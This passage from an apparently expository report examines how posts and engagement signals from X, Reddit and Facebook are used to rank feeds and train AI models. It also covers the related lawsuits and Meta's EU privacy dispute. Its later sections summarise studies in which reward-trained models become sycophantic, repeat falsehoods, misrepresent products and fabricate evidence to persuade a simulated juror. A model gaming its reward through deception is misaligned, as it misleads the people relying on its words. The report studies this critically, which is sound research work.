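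In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. This drop matters for any real product because people hold many values at once. Users may find it hard to tell whether a complicated set of preferences is having the effect they intended.

Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no relation to X's. The average Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a tau near zero. The experiments also didn't test whether people preferred the new feed or would keep using it. Every post in the new feed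 had already passed X's engagement filter, so a feed built from scratch on values might look quite different.

### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, because an answer has no consequences for the person giving it and people may say whatever makes them look good. Someone might enjoy a vicious tweet about a politician and still tell a researcher that they don't want more. This could explain some of the −0.18 for political tweets, but not the extra anger in the tweets, which doesn't depend on what anyone says they want. Readers' ratings could be biased in other ways, but GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and gave broadly similar results.

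The contrast between likes and replies is also fairly reliable. Epstein and colleagues compared both with the same survey answers, so even if people gave answers that made them look good, that alone would not easily explain why likes matched their stated values and replies didn't. The small number of replies is a bigger concern.

The −0.150 is more vulnerable, because a person's values may be a poor guide to what they want from a feed. Someone can care most about kindness and use X to follow football. In the slider experiment, the weights people chose for their feeds correlated on average only 0.39 with their answers to the values survey. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a related problem in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. People's general priorities matched the qualities they perceived in answers, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable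 text features meant to represent those qualities. Specific requests about length did predict how much weight people gave to length. Asking people whether they want more tweets like this one is therefore probably better evidence of what they want from a feed than asking what they value in life.

Even when people answer sincerely, it is unclear whether a feed should follow what they actually want to read or what they would ideally want to read. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained a model to predict each preference and used the two models to recommend articles to 6,488 new participants. The ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

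Where the two models disagreed, 52% of people chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. People enjoyed the "actual" articles more, at 4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But they felt better off after the "ideal" ones (3.91 against 3.20) and said they would pay about 19% more for that service. These benefits are self-reported, so they don't fully support the title's claim that users are better off, and the one choice the researchers observed directly favored the "actual" recommendations. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat a click as a complete record of what someone wants, since people can click on something, enjoy it and consider their time poorly spent.

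Survey data is also hard to collect. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a live news service for research whose unpaid volunteers mostly ignored its weekly surveys, even after the researchers cut them to one question per topic. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a summary of a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, lists the quantity and quality of survey data among the main barriers to using it.

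Platforms partly make up for having few survey answers by training a model on them to predict the rest, much as a reward model extends a few thousand human judgements to new text. Participants in the workshop agreed that many platforms already do this, and that it can improve user retention. Engagement still influences rankings most, partly because it is much easier to collect and partly because advertising revenue depends on how long people stay. But the conflict between engagement and what people value may be smaller than platforms fear. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which researchers lowered the ranking of posts that were hostile to the other political side, and people liked and shared posts as much as before.

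## Reddit: posts sold for training, votes used as preference labels

Reddit is a discussion site divided into hundreds of thousands of forums, called subreddits, on topics such as baking or employment law. People write posts and comments and vote them up or down. The score of a post or comment, often called its karma, is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. These scores appear publicly next to the text, unlike the clicks and viewing times behind X's feed, so anyone who copied the site got both writing to imitate and a judgement of it. AI developers have used the votes to choose training text, to label which of two answers is better, and to reward a chatbot. Reddit now sells access to its archive of posts and comments and sues companies that it accuses of taking it for free.

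### Votes in place of an editor

In 2019 OpenAI used Reddit's votes to choose the web pages its language model GPT-2 would learn from. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they didn't use Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because too much of it was unintelligible and paying people to pick out the good pages would have been "exceptionally expensive". Instead, they collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, which gave them 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and leaving out Wikipedia, they had just over 8 million documents, which they called WebText.

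Reddit's users had already sorted the links for their own reasons, which saved manual work. If an editor needed 30 seconds per link, checking just the 45 million links that passed would take 375,000 hours, or nearly 190 years of full-time work.

The threshold was low because scores start at one, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach 3 karma. Radford and colleagues took that score as a sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A filter like this can misjudge some pages and still be useful if it leaves out much more junk than good writing. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on any of them. But it was also more than ten times the size of OpenAI's previous model, so the result doesn't show how much the votes helped.

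### From scores to comparisons

A model trained on WebText learns to imitate a page with 3 karma and a page with 3,000 in the same way. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023, uses scores to compare comments. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments on the same post, each labelled with the comment that voters preferred. These comparisons have the same form as those InstructGPT's contractors produced, so a developer can use them to train a reward model in the same way.

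The simplest way to build such pairs would be to assume that the higher-scoring comment is the better one. This goes wrong because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. Suppose someone asks how to stop a cheesecake from cracking and gets three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 9 am | 3 pm | 4 pm |
| People who read it | 1,000 | 200 | 180 |
| Share of readers who upvote it | 4% | 10% | 25% |
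| Score | 41 | 21 | 46 |

Readers are more than twice as likely to upvote B as A, but A has nearly twice B's score because five times as many people saw it. The Stanford researchers therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. They would drop the pair of A and B but keep C as preferred to both. C scored higher than A with less than a fifth as many readers.

The rule is sensible, but it excludes every pair in which the earlier comment really was better. It also makes the later comment the preferred one in every remaining pair. A model trained on these pairs isn't given the timestamps, but it could learn to favour signs that a comment came later, such as correcting somebody else's answer, whether or not they make the comment more helpful.

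The timing rule also doesn't correct for herding. According to Stanford's documentation for SHP, a high score makes further upvotes more likely. If C's first few readers happen to like it, later readers see its high score and may judge it more kindly. The label can therefore differ from what the same people would have chosen without seeing the scores.

The researchers also left out posts that scored below 10, comments that nobody had upvoted, and anything by moderators or deleted accounts. To keep a few huge threads from dominating, they collected at most 50 comments per post, which can still form up to 1,225 pairs.

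The researchers trained a model on SHP and on chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It picked the comment that voters preferred 72.8% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices about as accurately, although those comparisons were of a different kind. The SHP researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one.

### What a vote measures

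SHP draws on 18 large subreddits where people ask questions, chosen because users there were expected to reward helpful answers. But users can also vote for a comment because they enjoyed it. In one pair from the dataset, someone with ten pounds of raspberries wants a quicter way than tweezers to take them apart. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down connective tissue. The other says that raspberry stains fade, so "she" will soon have only photographs of the stains on her dress. A contractor told to reward helpfulness would choose the enzyme, but a Reddit user could vote for either.

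Votes can also record agreement. About 41,600 of the comparisons come from ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and an upvote there may mean only that the voter already held the view.

Another 30,500 comparisons come from subreddits for legal and medical questions, where most voters probably can't check the answer and may judge it by how clear and confident it sounds. Stanford's documentation warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments don't cite sources. AskHistorians is an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies less than 1% of the comparisons.

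The voters are also an unusual group. The same documentation, citing the Pew Research Center, describes Reddit's users as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. It has no figures for individual subreddits, and people who vote or comment may differ from those who only read. SHP's choice of subreddits narrows the group further, with a quarter of its comparisons coming from two subreddits about cooking and baking and about a sixth from AskEngineers. Training a general chatbot on SHP therefore gives a lot of weight to the preferences of cooks and engineers.

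### A chatbot rewarded for predicted karma

In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, a paper for the FLAIRS artificial intelligence conference, Scott and Roberts (2026) proposed using Reddit votes as a reward. They hoped to teach chatbots to recognise social cues, such as when a joke or some sympathy would be welcome. The abstract reports gains in humour and engagement but gives no figures. In a fuller paper, *KARMA* (2026), the same researchers write that the FLAIRS paper contains no empirical evaluation. *KARMA* includes measurements, but none of engagement, so there is little reason to rely on the reported gain in engagement.

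*KARMA* collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits and labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. A reply to a comment with 200 points would need 80. This adjusts for audience size, since 80 points is a lot in a small subreddit and very little in a large one. Unlike SHP, it doesn't adjust for timing, so a good reply posted a day late may still fall below the threshold.

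A small language model then learned to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. It was right 70.8% of the time on comments outside its training data. Scott and Roberts used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning for six other models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model, one on ordinary chatbot conversations, so that Reddit influenced it only through the reward, and one on Reddit conversations. The table shows how many of the six models got better or worse on each test.

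| Test | Practice on ordinary chats | Practice on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 better | 6 better |
| Toxic language | 5 better, 1 worse | 3 better, 3 worse |
| Stereotyped bias | 6 better | 5 better, 1 worse |
| Truthfulness | 6 worse | 3 better, 3 worse |

The humour gains were consistent but tiny, the largest being from 0.498 to 0.527. Half the test items are jokes, so if these scores are accuracies, even the best model did barely better than guessing. Recognising jokes is also a narrow test of whether a chatbot can judge a social situation.

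Training with the reward alone mostly made models less toxic, lowering the toxicity score of one model with 7 billion parameters from 0.068 to 0.038. Training on Reddit conversations raised the same model's score to 0.078. A developer may therefore be able to learn from the votes while picking up less of the site's abuse, by not training the user-facing model on the posts.

The bias results are harder to interpret. The test compares the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it assigns to a version that contradicts the stereotype. Scott and Roberts count a lower score as better, but five of the six models started below zero. If zero means no preference, lowering their scores further doesn't obviously make them fairer. Racial bias didn't improve along with the other kinds, even without Reddit text, and the researchers suspect the reward model itself was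 the cause.

The most worrying result is for truthfulness, measured by whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All six models got worse when they practised on ordinary chats, while their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.01. They apparently kept their knowledge but repeated popular falsehoods more often. Scott and Roberts attribute the problem to the reward, not to exposure to bad text. Three of the models that practised on Reddit conversations became more truthful, which contradicts the paper's claim that the loss was consistent across all conditions. All the models are small by current standards, and larger ones might respond differently.

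When the researchers also gave the reward model each comment's subreddit and posting time, its predictions of karma improved by three or four percent. A comment's score therefore depends partly on where and when it appeared, as the timing rule in SHP assumes. But for one of the two models they trained, the more accurate reward model gave worse results than the version without this information, leaving the model more toxic and more sycophantic than before any of this training. Results for the other model were mixed. The reward model had plausibly learned shortcuts, such as which subreddits' users vote generously, that don't help a model write a good reply.

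### Licences and who they leave out

Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), these and other companies pay to train AI systems on public comments from Reddit, which has more than 100 million daily users. News reports in February 2024 put Google's payment at about $60 million a year.

A licence has value only if the same text is hard to get without one. Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content* reports that Reddit slowed unknown web crawlers in 2024 and restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in August 2025. These limits also affect people outside AI companies. SHP was scraped from Reddit without a written agreement, and *KARMA* relied on a public copy of the site, so much of what outsiders know about training on votes comes from access that Reddit has been restricting.

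Reddit argues that licences also protect its users. According to The Decoder, the company says that unless a developer has a licence or a connection to Reddit's compliance system, nobody can confirm whether the developer's model still contains posts that users have deleted. The concern is reasonable, but a licence solves only part of the problem. A developer can remove a deleted post from its stored data, but a model already trained on the post doesn't change until someone retrains it. Other pages may also have quoted the post. The WebText samples that OpenAI's researchers printed in 2019 include a passage quoting a politician's "now-deleted post".

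### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on June 4, 2025, alleging that Anthropic had trained Claude on Reddit data since December 2021. PPC Land lists ExplainLikeImFive and WritingPrompts among the subreddits named in the complaint, and ExplainLikeImFive is also in SHP. Reuters' *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had blocked its bots from the site. Reddit wants Anthropic to compensate it for lost licence fees and delete models that contain its content. Anthropic disagrees with the claims and says it will defend itself "vigorously".

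So far, the main dispute has been over which court should hear the case. Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copying, which federal copyright law governs. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. She found that each claim involved something besides copying, such as breaking the site's terms of access, burdening its servers, or interfering with the privacy promises Reddit makes to its users (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

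This matters because AI companies have defended training on books as fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach-of-contract claims. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic broke the contract. Some passages in her order read as though she did, but Rijo points out that they are based on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits.

### The suit against Perplexity and the scrapers

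In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three companies that collect web data: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. The case is about using posts to answer questions, not to train a model. When someone asks a question, Perplexity allegedly looks up snippets of Reddit posts and gives them to its AI as source material.

Reddit (2025) alleges in its complaint that the data companies disguised their programs as ordinary people and copied Reddit posts from Google's search results rather than directly from Reddit. According to Reddit, they opened almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also set a trap using content it compares to marked bills, and argues that this content could have reached Perplexity only through Google.

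On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi continue (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). American law forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and the judge accepted that Google's defences against bots could count as such technology even though any person can read the same pages. The judge compared them to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

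The New York court dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law already covered them, whereas Judge Thompson had let claims with the same names survive against Anthropic. The rulings differed largely because of what Reddit had alleged, since the New York claims were mainly about copying. The New York case was still active in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

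The defendants and their supporters object that Reddit is charging for other people's work. Users keep the copyright in what they post. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, sees such suits as an attempt to charge for access to the open web. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* quotes Perplexity calling the suit against it a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI.

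The New York judge rejected the ownership objection at this stage because Reddit itself wrote tens of thousands of the posts and comments, and because the law allows anyone injured by the circumvention to sue. The court also took seriously the harm to Reddit's reputation if scrapers keep posts that users delete, since people may write more candidly about addiction or fertility when they can take a post back. That gives users an interest in the outcome but no say over the licences. In Europe, data protection law can give people rights over their public posts that don't depend on copyright.

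### Posts written to win votes

Reddit sells its archive as a record of people talking to one another. Automated posts make that record less useful, particularly when their authors design them to win votes. The blog 2084 describes training a language model on Reddit-style posts labelled with their scores, so that it learned how a post with 5 points differs from one with 1,000. The blogger could then request a post about a product with a score of 500 or 1,000, and the model would adjust the post's tone and length to match.

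It is unclear how common this is or how well such posts do, but they could make both the text and the votes that developers take from Reddit less useful. A model trained on the text learns to copy another model's imitation of a popular Redditor, and a reward model trained on the votes learns to give high scores to whatever the first model did to win them. Votes are also easy to fake. Two extra accounts would have been enough to get a page past WebText's threshold, and people have had much more reason to try since it became known that developers use votes to choose training data.

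Older posts are less likely to be AI-written. SHP includes only posts from before 2023, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Developers who want to know how people talk about this year's products or news have to use newer posts, and it is harder to tell whether a person wrote those.

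## Training on what is popular: experiments with social media posts

Developers can use popularity to choose which existing text a model learns to imitate, as OpenAI did when it used Reddit karma to select web pages for GPT-2. They can also have a model write new text and train it towards whatever an audience prefers. The two uses can fail differently. A model that imitates thousands of short viral posts may learn to answer in one line. A model trained to win likes may learn to exaggerate a death toll, even if nothing in its training text did so. Two papers from October 2025 tested these uses separately, and research from 2026 helps to show how far their results apply.

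### Popularity as a filter

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) named their paper *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* after a slang term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. They drew two sets of posts, each containing 1.22 million tokens, from a million public posts on Twitter/X. The "junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had no reactions.

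The researchers then continued pretraining four existing chatbots on these posts. One was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the other three were Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Each model went through the posts three times and then trained on 5,000 examples of following instructions. Without this last step, a model might have scored low only because it had forgotten how to respond to a question.

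The table shows Llama's results. The first test consists of school science questions, which the model should reason through step by step. The second requires finding information in a long text. The third measures how far the model complies with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse.

| Text used for the extra training | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
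| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Scores generally got worse as the share of junk rose, but training on a mixture with 20% junk worked about as well as training on the control posts alone. The control posts are also an odd comparison, since only 1.3% of the posts in the collection were that long. Random posts are closer to what a company would get by scraping the site, and training on them caused most of the damage on the long-text and safety tests.

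The science questions give the clearest evidence that the junk posts did more harm than other text. Training on random posts or ordinary web pages lowered the science score by about the same amount, and training on junk posts lowered it by nearly ten points more.

### Popularity, length and content

The junk posts were both popular and short, so Xing and colleagues also tested each property separately. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points on the science questions, compared with 10 points for length alone. Length mattered more on the other two tests, especially safety, where the gap was 28.6 points for length and 6.4 for popularity.

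The model isn't given the number of likes a post received, so popularity can only affect it through the text. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, as one might expect from the audits of X's feed. The experiment doesn't show whether tone, topic or something else caused the lower scores.

The researchers also sorted posts by content, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to separate clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting from factual or thoughtful posts. Its labels agreed with human judgements 76% of the time. Llama scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on the bad posts and 76.6 after training on the good ones. Mixing in 20% good posts removed that gap. Even training on the good posts raised the safety risk score from 61.4 to 83.8. Earlier research had found that harmless further training can undo a chatbot's safety training, which probably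 explains much of the safety result.

### Skipped reasoning and attempts at repair

When asked to think step by step, the junk-trained Llama often gave only an answer. It got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and GPT-4o-mini found no reasoning in about 75% of those cases. A version trained on short posts regardless of popularity got 402 wrong, with no reasoning in about 30% of them, so the brevity of the posts alone doesn't explain the missing reasoning.

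Much of the damage may be to this habit of reasoning rather than to the model's knowledge. The gap between junk and control was 4.6 points when the models answered directly and 14.9 points when they were asked to reason.

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the damaged model. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made it write more reasoning but make more mistakes. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, though some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. The team also increased the instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which came to 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still worse than the original, by 17.3 points on the science questions, 9 points on long texts and 17.4 points on safety.

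The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, which may be too strong. One of their repairs was further training on ordinary web pages, but the table shows that training on such pages lowered an undamaged Llama's science score by more than ten points. The same treatment was therefore unlikely to fully restore a damaged one.

### Would this happen in a real training run?

Llama was the most sensitive to junk posts of the four models. On the science questions, the gap between control and junk was 4.5 points for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 3.9 points for a newer one with 4 billion. The personality results, which attracted attention because junk seemed to make models more "psychopathic", depend even more on Llama. Its psychopathy score on a questionnaire was 75.7 after training on junk and 39.7 after training on the control posts, while the 7-billion-parameter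 Qwen model scored about 1 or less in both cases.

Xing and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the junk, and it lost about five points on the science questions when answering directly. They compared it only with the original model, so training on any text might have caused some of that loss.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write nearly everything. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6 to 18.7. Training on the same number of Reddit posts instead lowered the score to 21.4, so AI authorship probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Brach and colleagues suggest that social media text in general makes models less truthful. However, they didn't train a model on other kinds of text, so the cause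 could be further training of almost any kind.

Developers also mix and filter their data. The brain rot experiment further trained a finished model on a small amount of one kind of text. This is more like a company updating a chatbot on recent posts than like pretraining, where posts are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

Junk may do little harm in pretraining. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models from scratch on a sample of Common Crawl, the public web archive that OpenAI had rejected for GPT-2, and on five filtered versions of the same sample. Their smallest model did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered text for enough passes. Some models improved when the training data also included documents with their words in random order, presumably because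 related words still appeared in the same document.

This is compatible with the brain rot result. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, not whether they reason or refuse harmful requests. Their filters also removed a lot of useful text along with the junk, and the strictest kept about 2% of the sample. The advantage of unfiltered text appears only with a lot of computing power, so filtering can still make sense for a developer on a limited budget. Together, the studies suggest that popular short posts are riskier in a late, narrow update than as a small part of pretraining.

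### Popularity as a goal

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, the model wrote two versions, reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each commented on both versions and picked one. The model learned to imitate the version most of them picked, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments, which might help it learn why a version won.

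This is a form of rejection sampling, so the model still learns by imitating filtered text. But the model wrote that text itself, so training pushes it towards whatever gets selected, whether that is clearer writing or an invented selling point.

The next table gives the results for text feedback. "Wins" is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's. A score of 50% would mean no improvement. The other columns show how many messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

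| Task and problem | Qwen wins | Qwen flagged | Llama wins | Llama flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
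| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten problem rates rose after training, but most of the increases were small. The largest that El and Zou report is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 flagged posts to 49 out of 1,024. For the same model, encouragement of harm rose by about three posts. The one rate that fell was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

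"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the test detects, which is any number that doesn't appear in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would miss a false claim without numbers, and would flag a true figure from outside the source.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. There were no actual purchases, and the 6.3% figure means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%. The two figures also come from different training methods. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% with the method that produced the 6.3% figure.

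### How much depends on the simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged across models and methods, populist language again rose, by 19%, as did misrepresentation, by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. The increases in populist language and misrepresentation therefore look more reliable than the other effects.

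They also asked people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the gains weren't specific to GPT-4o-mini, though only 38 people gave these answers. The result doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular. Some companies use real users' reactions as a reward, and those users might also know when a claim is false and penalise it.

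More importantly, El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on versions picked at random, so some of the extra misrepresentation could come from training a model on its own writing, whatever the audience thinks of it. The brain rot and Moltbook experiments both show how much a comparison like this can change the interpretation.

### Stronger pressure to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with full reinforcement learning. The models played the prosecutor in real criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the increase in that probability. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check claims against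 it more reliably than in an open-ended debate.

The smaller of two Qwen models raised the probability given by a juror who started at 10% by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, both models also made up more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

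Across 8,800 games, misrepresentation and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument. Either kind can earn a reward based only on the juror's belief, and training reinforces whichever is easier for the model. The experiment used small models and a simulated juror, and the same language model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

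The models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, even though the fabrications became more obvious, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Teaching the models to spot fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The most effective approach was to tell them which tactics were acceptable, train them briefly on honest examples and lower their reward when they used dishonest tactics.

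## Facebook and Instagram posts: the dispute over Meta's AI training in Europe

Meta holds roughly two decades of posts from Facebook and Instagram, and in 2024 it planned to train its AI models on what European adults had made public there. Regulators, consumer groups and privacy campaigners have been arguing since about whether it needs people's consent. Meta has mostly prevailed so far. It began the training in May 2025 without asking for consent, and people who don't want their data used have to object.

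### The plan and the pause

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the plan in March 2024, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The commission leads data protection oversight of Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. Users heard in June, when Meta emailed them about a new privacy policy. In *AI hot mess* (2025), the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch calls the email cryptic. She writes that Meta hid the option to object so well that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it.

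On June 6 noyb, a group that the lawyer Max Schrems founded to get European privacy law enforced, announced complaints in 11 countries. It objected that the new policy covered private as well as public data and gave people no effective right to be forgotten. Meta answered that it would use only public content, and that its AI would work better for Europeans if it were trained on data that "reflect their cultures, languages and history". This argument has some merit, because a model trained mostly on American text may write correct German but miss regional humor.

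Ireland's Data Protection Commission had its own concerns, and on June 14, 2024, it welcomed Meta's decision to pause its AI training plans (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*).

### Legitimate interest and its test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, even if that person has made it public. An organisation that uses such information needs one of the six legal bases listed in the GDPR, such as consent. Meta relies on another, legitimate interest, which lets an organisation use data without asking first, as long as it passes a test and people can object.

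The test has three parts:

- **Purpose.** The organisation must be pursuing a real and lawful interest, which can be a commercial one.
- **Necessity.** It must need the data, so the test fails if a less intrusive method would work as well.
- **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the organisation's interest. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably have expected.

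It wasn't clear how this applied to language models, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators agree on common positions. The opinion, published that December, accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest to train a model, but only if regulators find that the particular case passes the test. A developer is more likely to pass if it masks people's identities, lets them object without giving a reason, and gives them time to object before training starts.

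Other parts of the opinion were less welcome to developers. The Board said a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training data. If a developer broke the law in training a model, regulators can even order the model's deletion.

### The restart

On April 14, 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training, and it set May 27 as the start date. Ísland.is warned Icelanders in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025) that the training would cover existing public posts, photos and comments as well as new ones. Burger reported for Reuters that it would also cover people's conversations with Meta's AI.

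In its statement, the Irish regulator listed the changes Meta had made since 2024. Meta had notified all users, made the objection form easier to use, and given people longer to object or to switch old posts to private. It had also added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's outputs. The regulator did not declare the plan lawful, but ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentary from a law and economics think tank, took the statement to imply that the regulator did not object to Meta's reliance on legitimate interest.

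### Testing an old post

Suppose that in 2015 a woman named Jana wrote a public Facebook post: "Just picked up my neighbour Peter Brandt from the clinic. Three months sober!" Ten years later, Meta wants to train AI on the post, which names Peter even though he has never had a Facebook account.

The purpose is the easy part. Meta wants a chatbot that handles everyday German, and hardly anyone disputes that a company may want this.

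Necessity is harder to judge because it depends on whether we consider one post or the whole collection. The model would be practically the same without Jana's post, or without any other single post, but Meta needs some posts to learn from. It seems fairer to ask whether Meta needs all of them. The company could skip older posts or posts about health, or train only on posts by people who agreed. dpa-AFX, a German news agency, reports a campaigner's figure of up to 400 million European users who might claim damages. If a tenth of that number consented, Meta would have the posts of 40 million people, although they might not be typical users.

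Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group, argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary or proportionate. *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, similarly questions whether using all public content, however irrelevant or sensitive, fits the GDPR's rule that organisations should process only the data they need. Pesch adds that probably nobody, including Meta, knew whether the posts would improve its models much. The experiments with posts from X and Moltbook give that doubt some support, since the models did worse on several tests afterwards. But those tests didn't measure knowledge of European languages and culture, which Meta says is its aim.

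The balance differs for Jana and Peter. Jana chose to publish the post, Meta notified her, and she can object. Her best argument is that nobody in 2015 expected a remark to friends to train a chatbot, and the Maltese regulator says such reuse may not be compatible with the reason people shared the data.

Peter made no choice, and he has no account through which Meta could notify him. According to Pesch, Meta has no process for objecting to the use of personal data in someone else's post. Even people who have objected can end up in the training data if another user mentions them publicly. Peter's only practical option is to ask Jana to delete the post or make it private, and he may not know it exists.

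The post also reveals something about Peter's health. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and a few other sensitive subjects, and legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using it. There is an exception for facts that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might cover a post by Jana about her own drinking, but it doesn't cover what she wrote about Peter.

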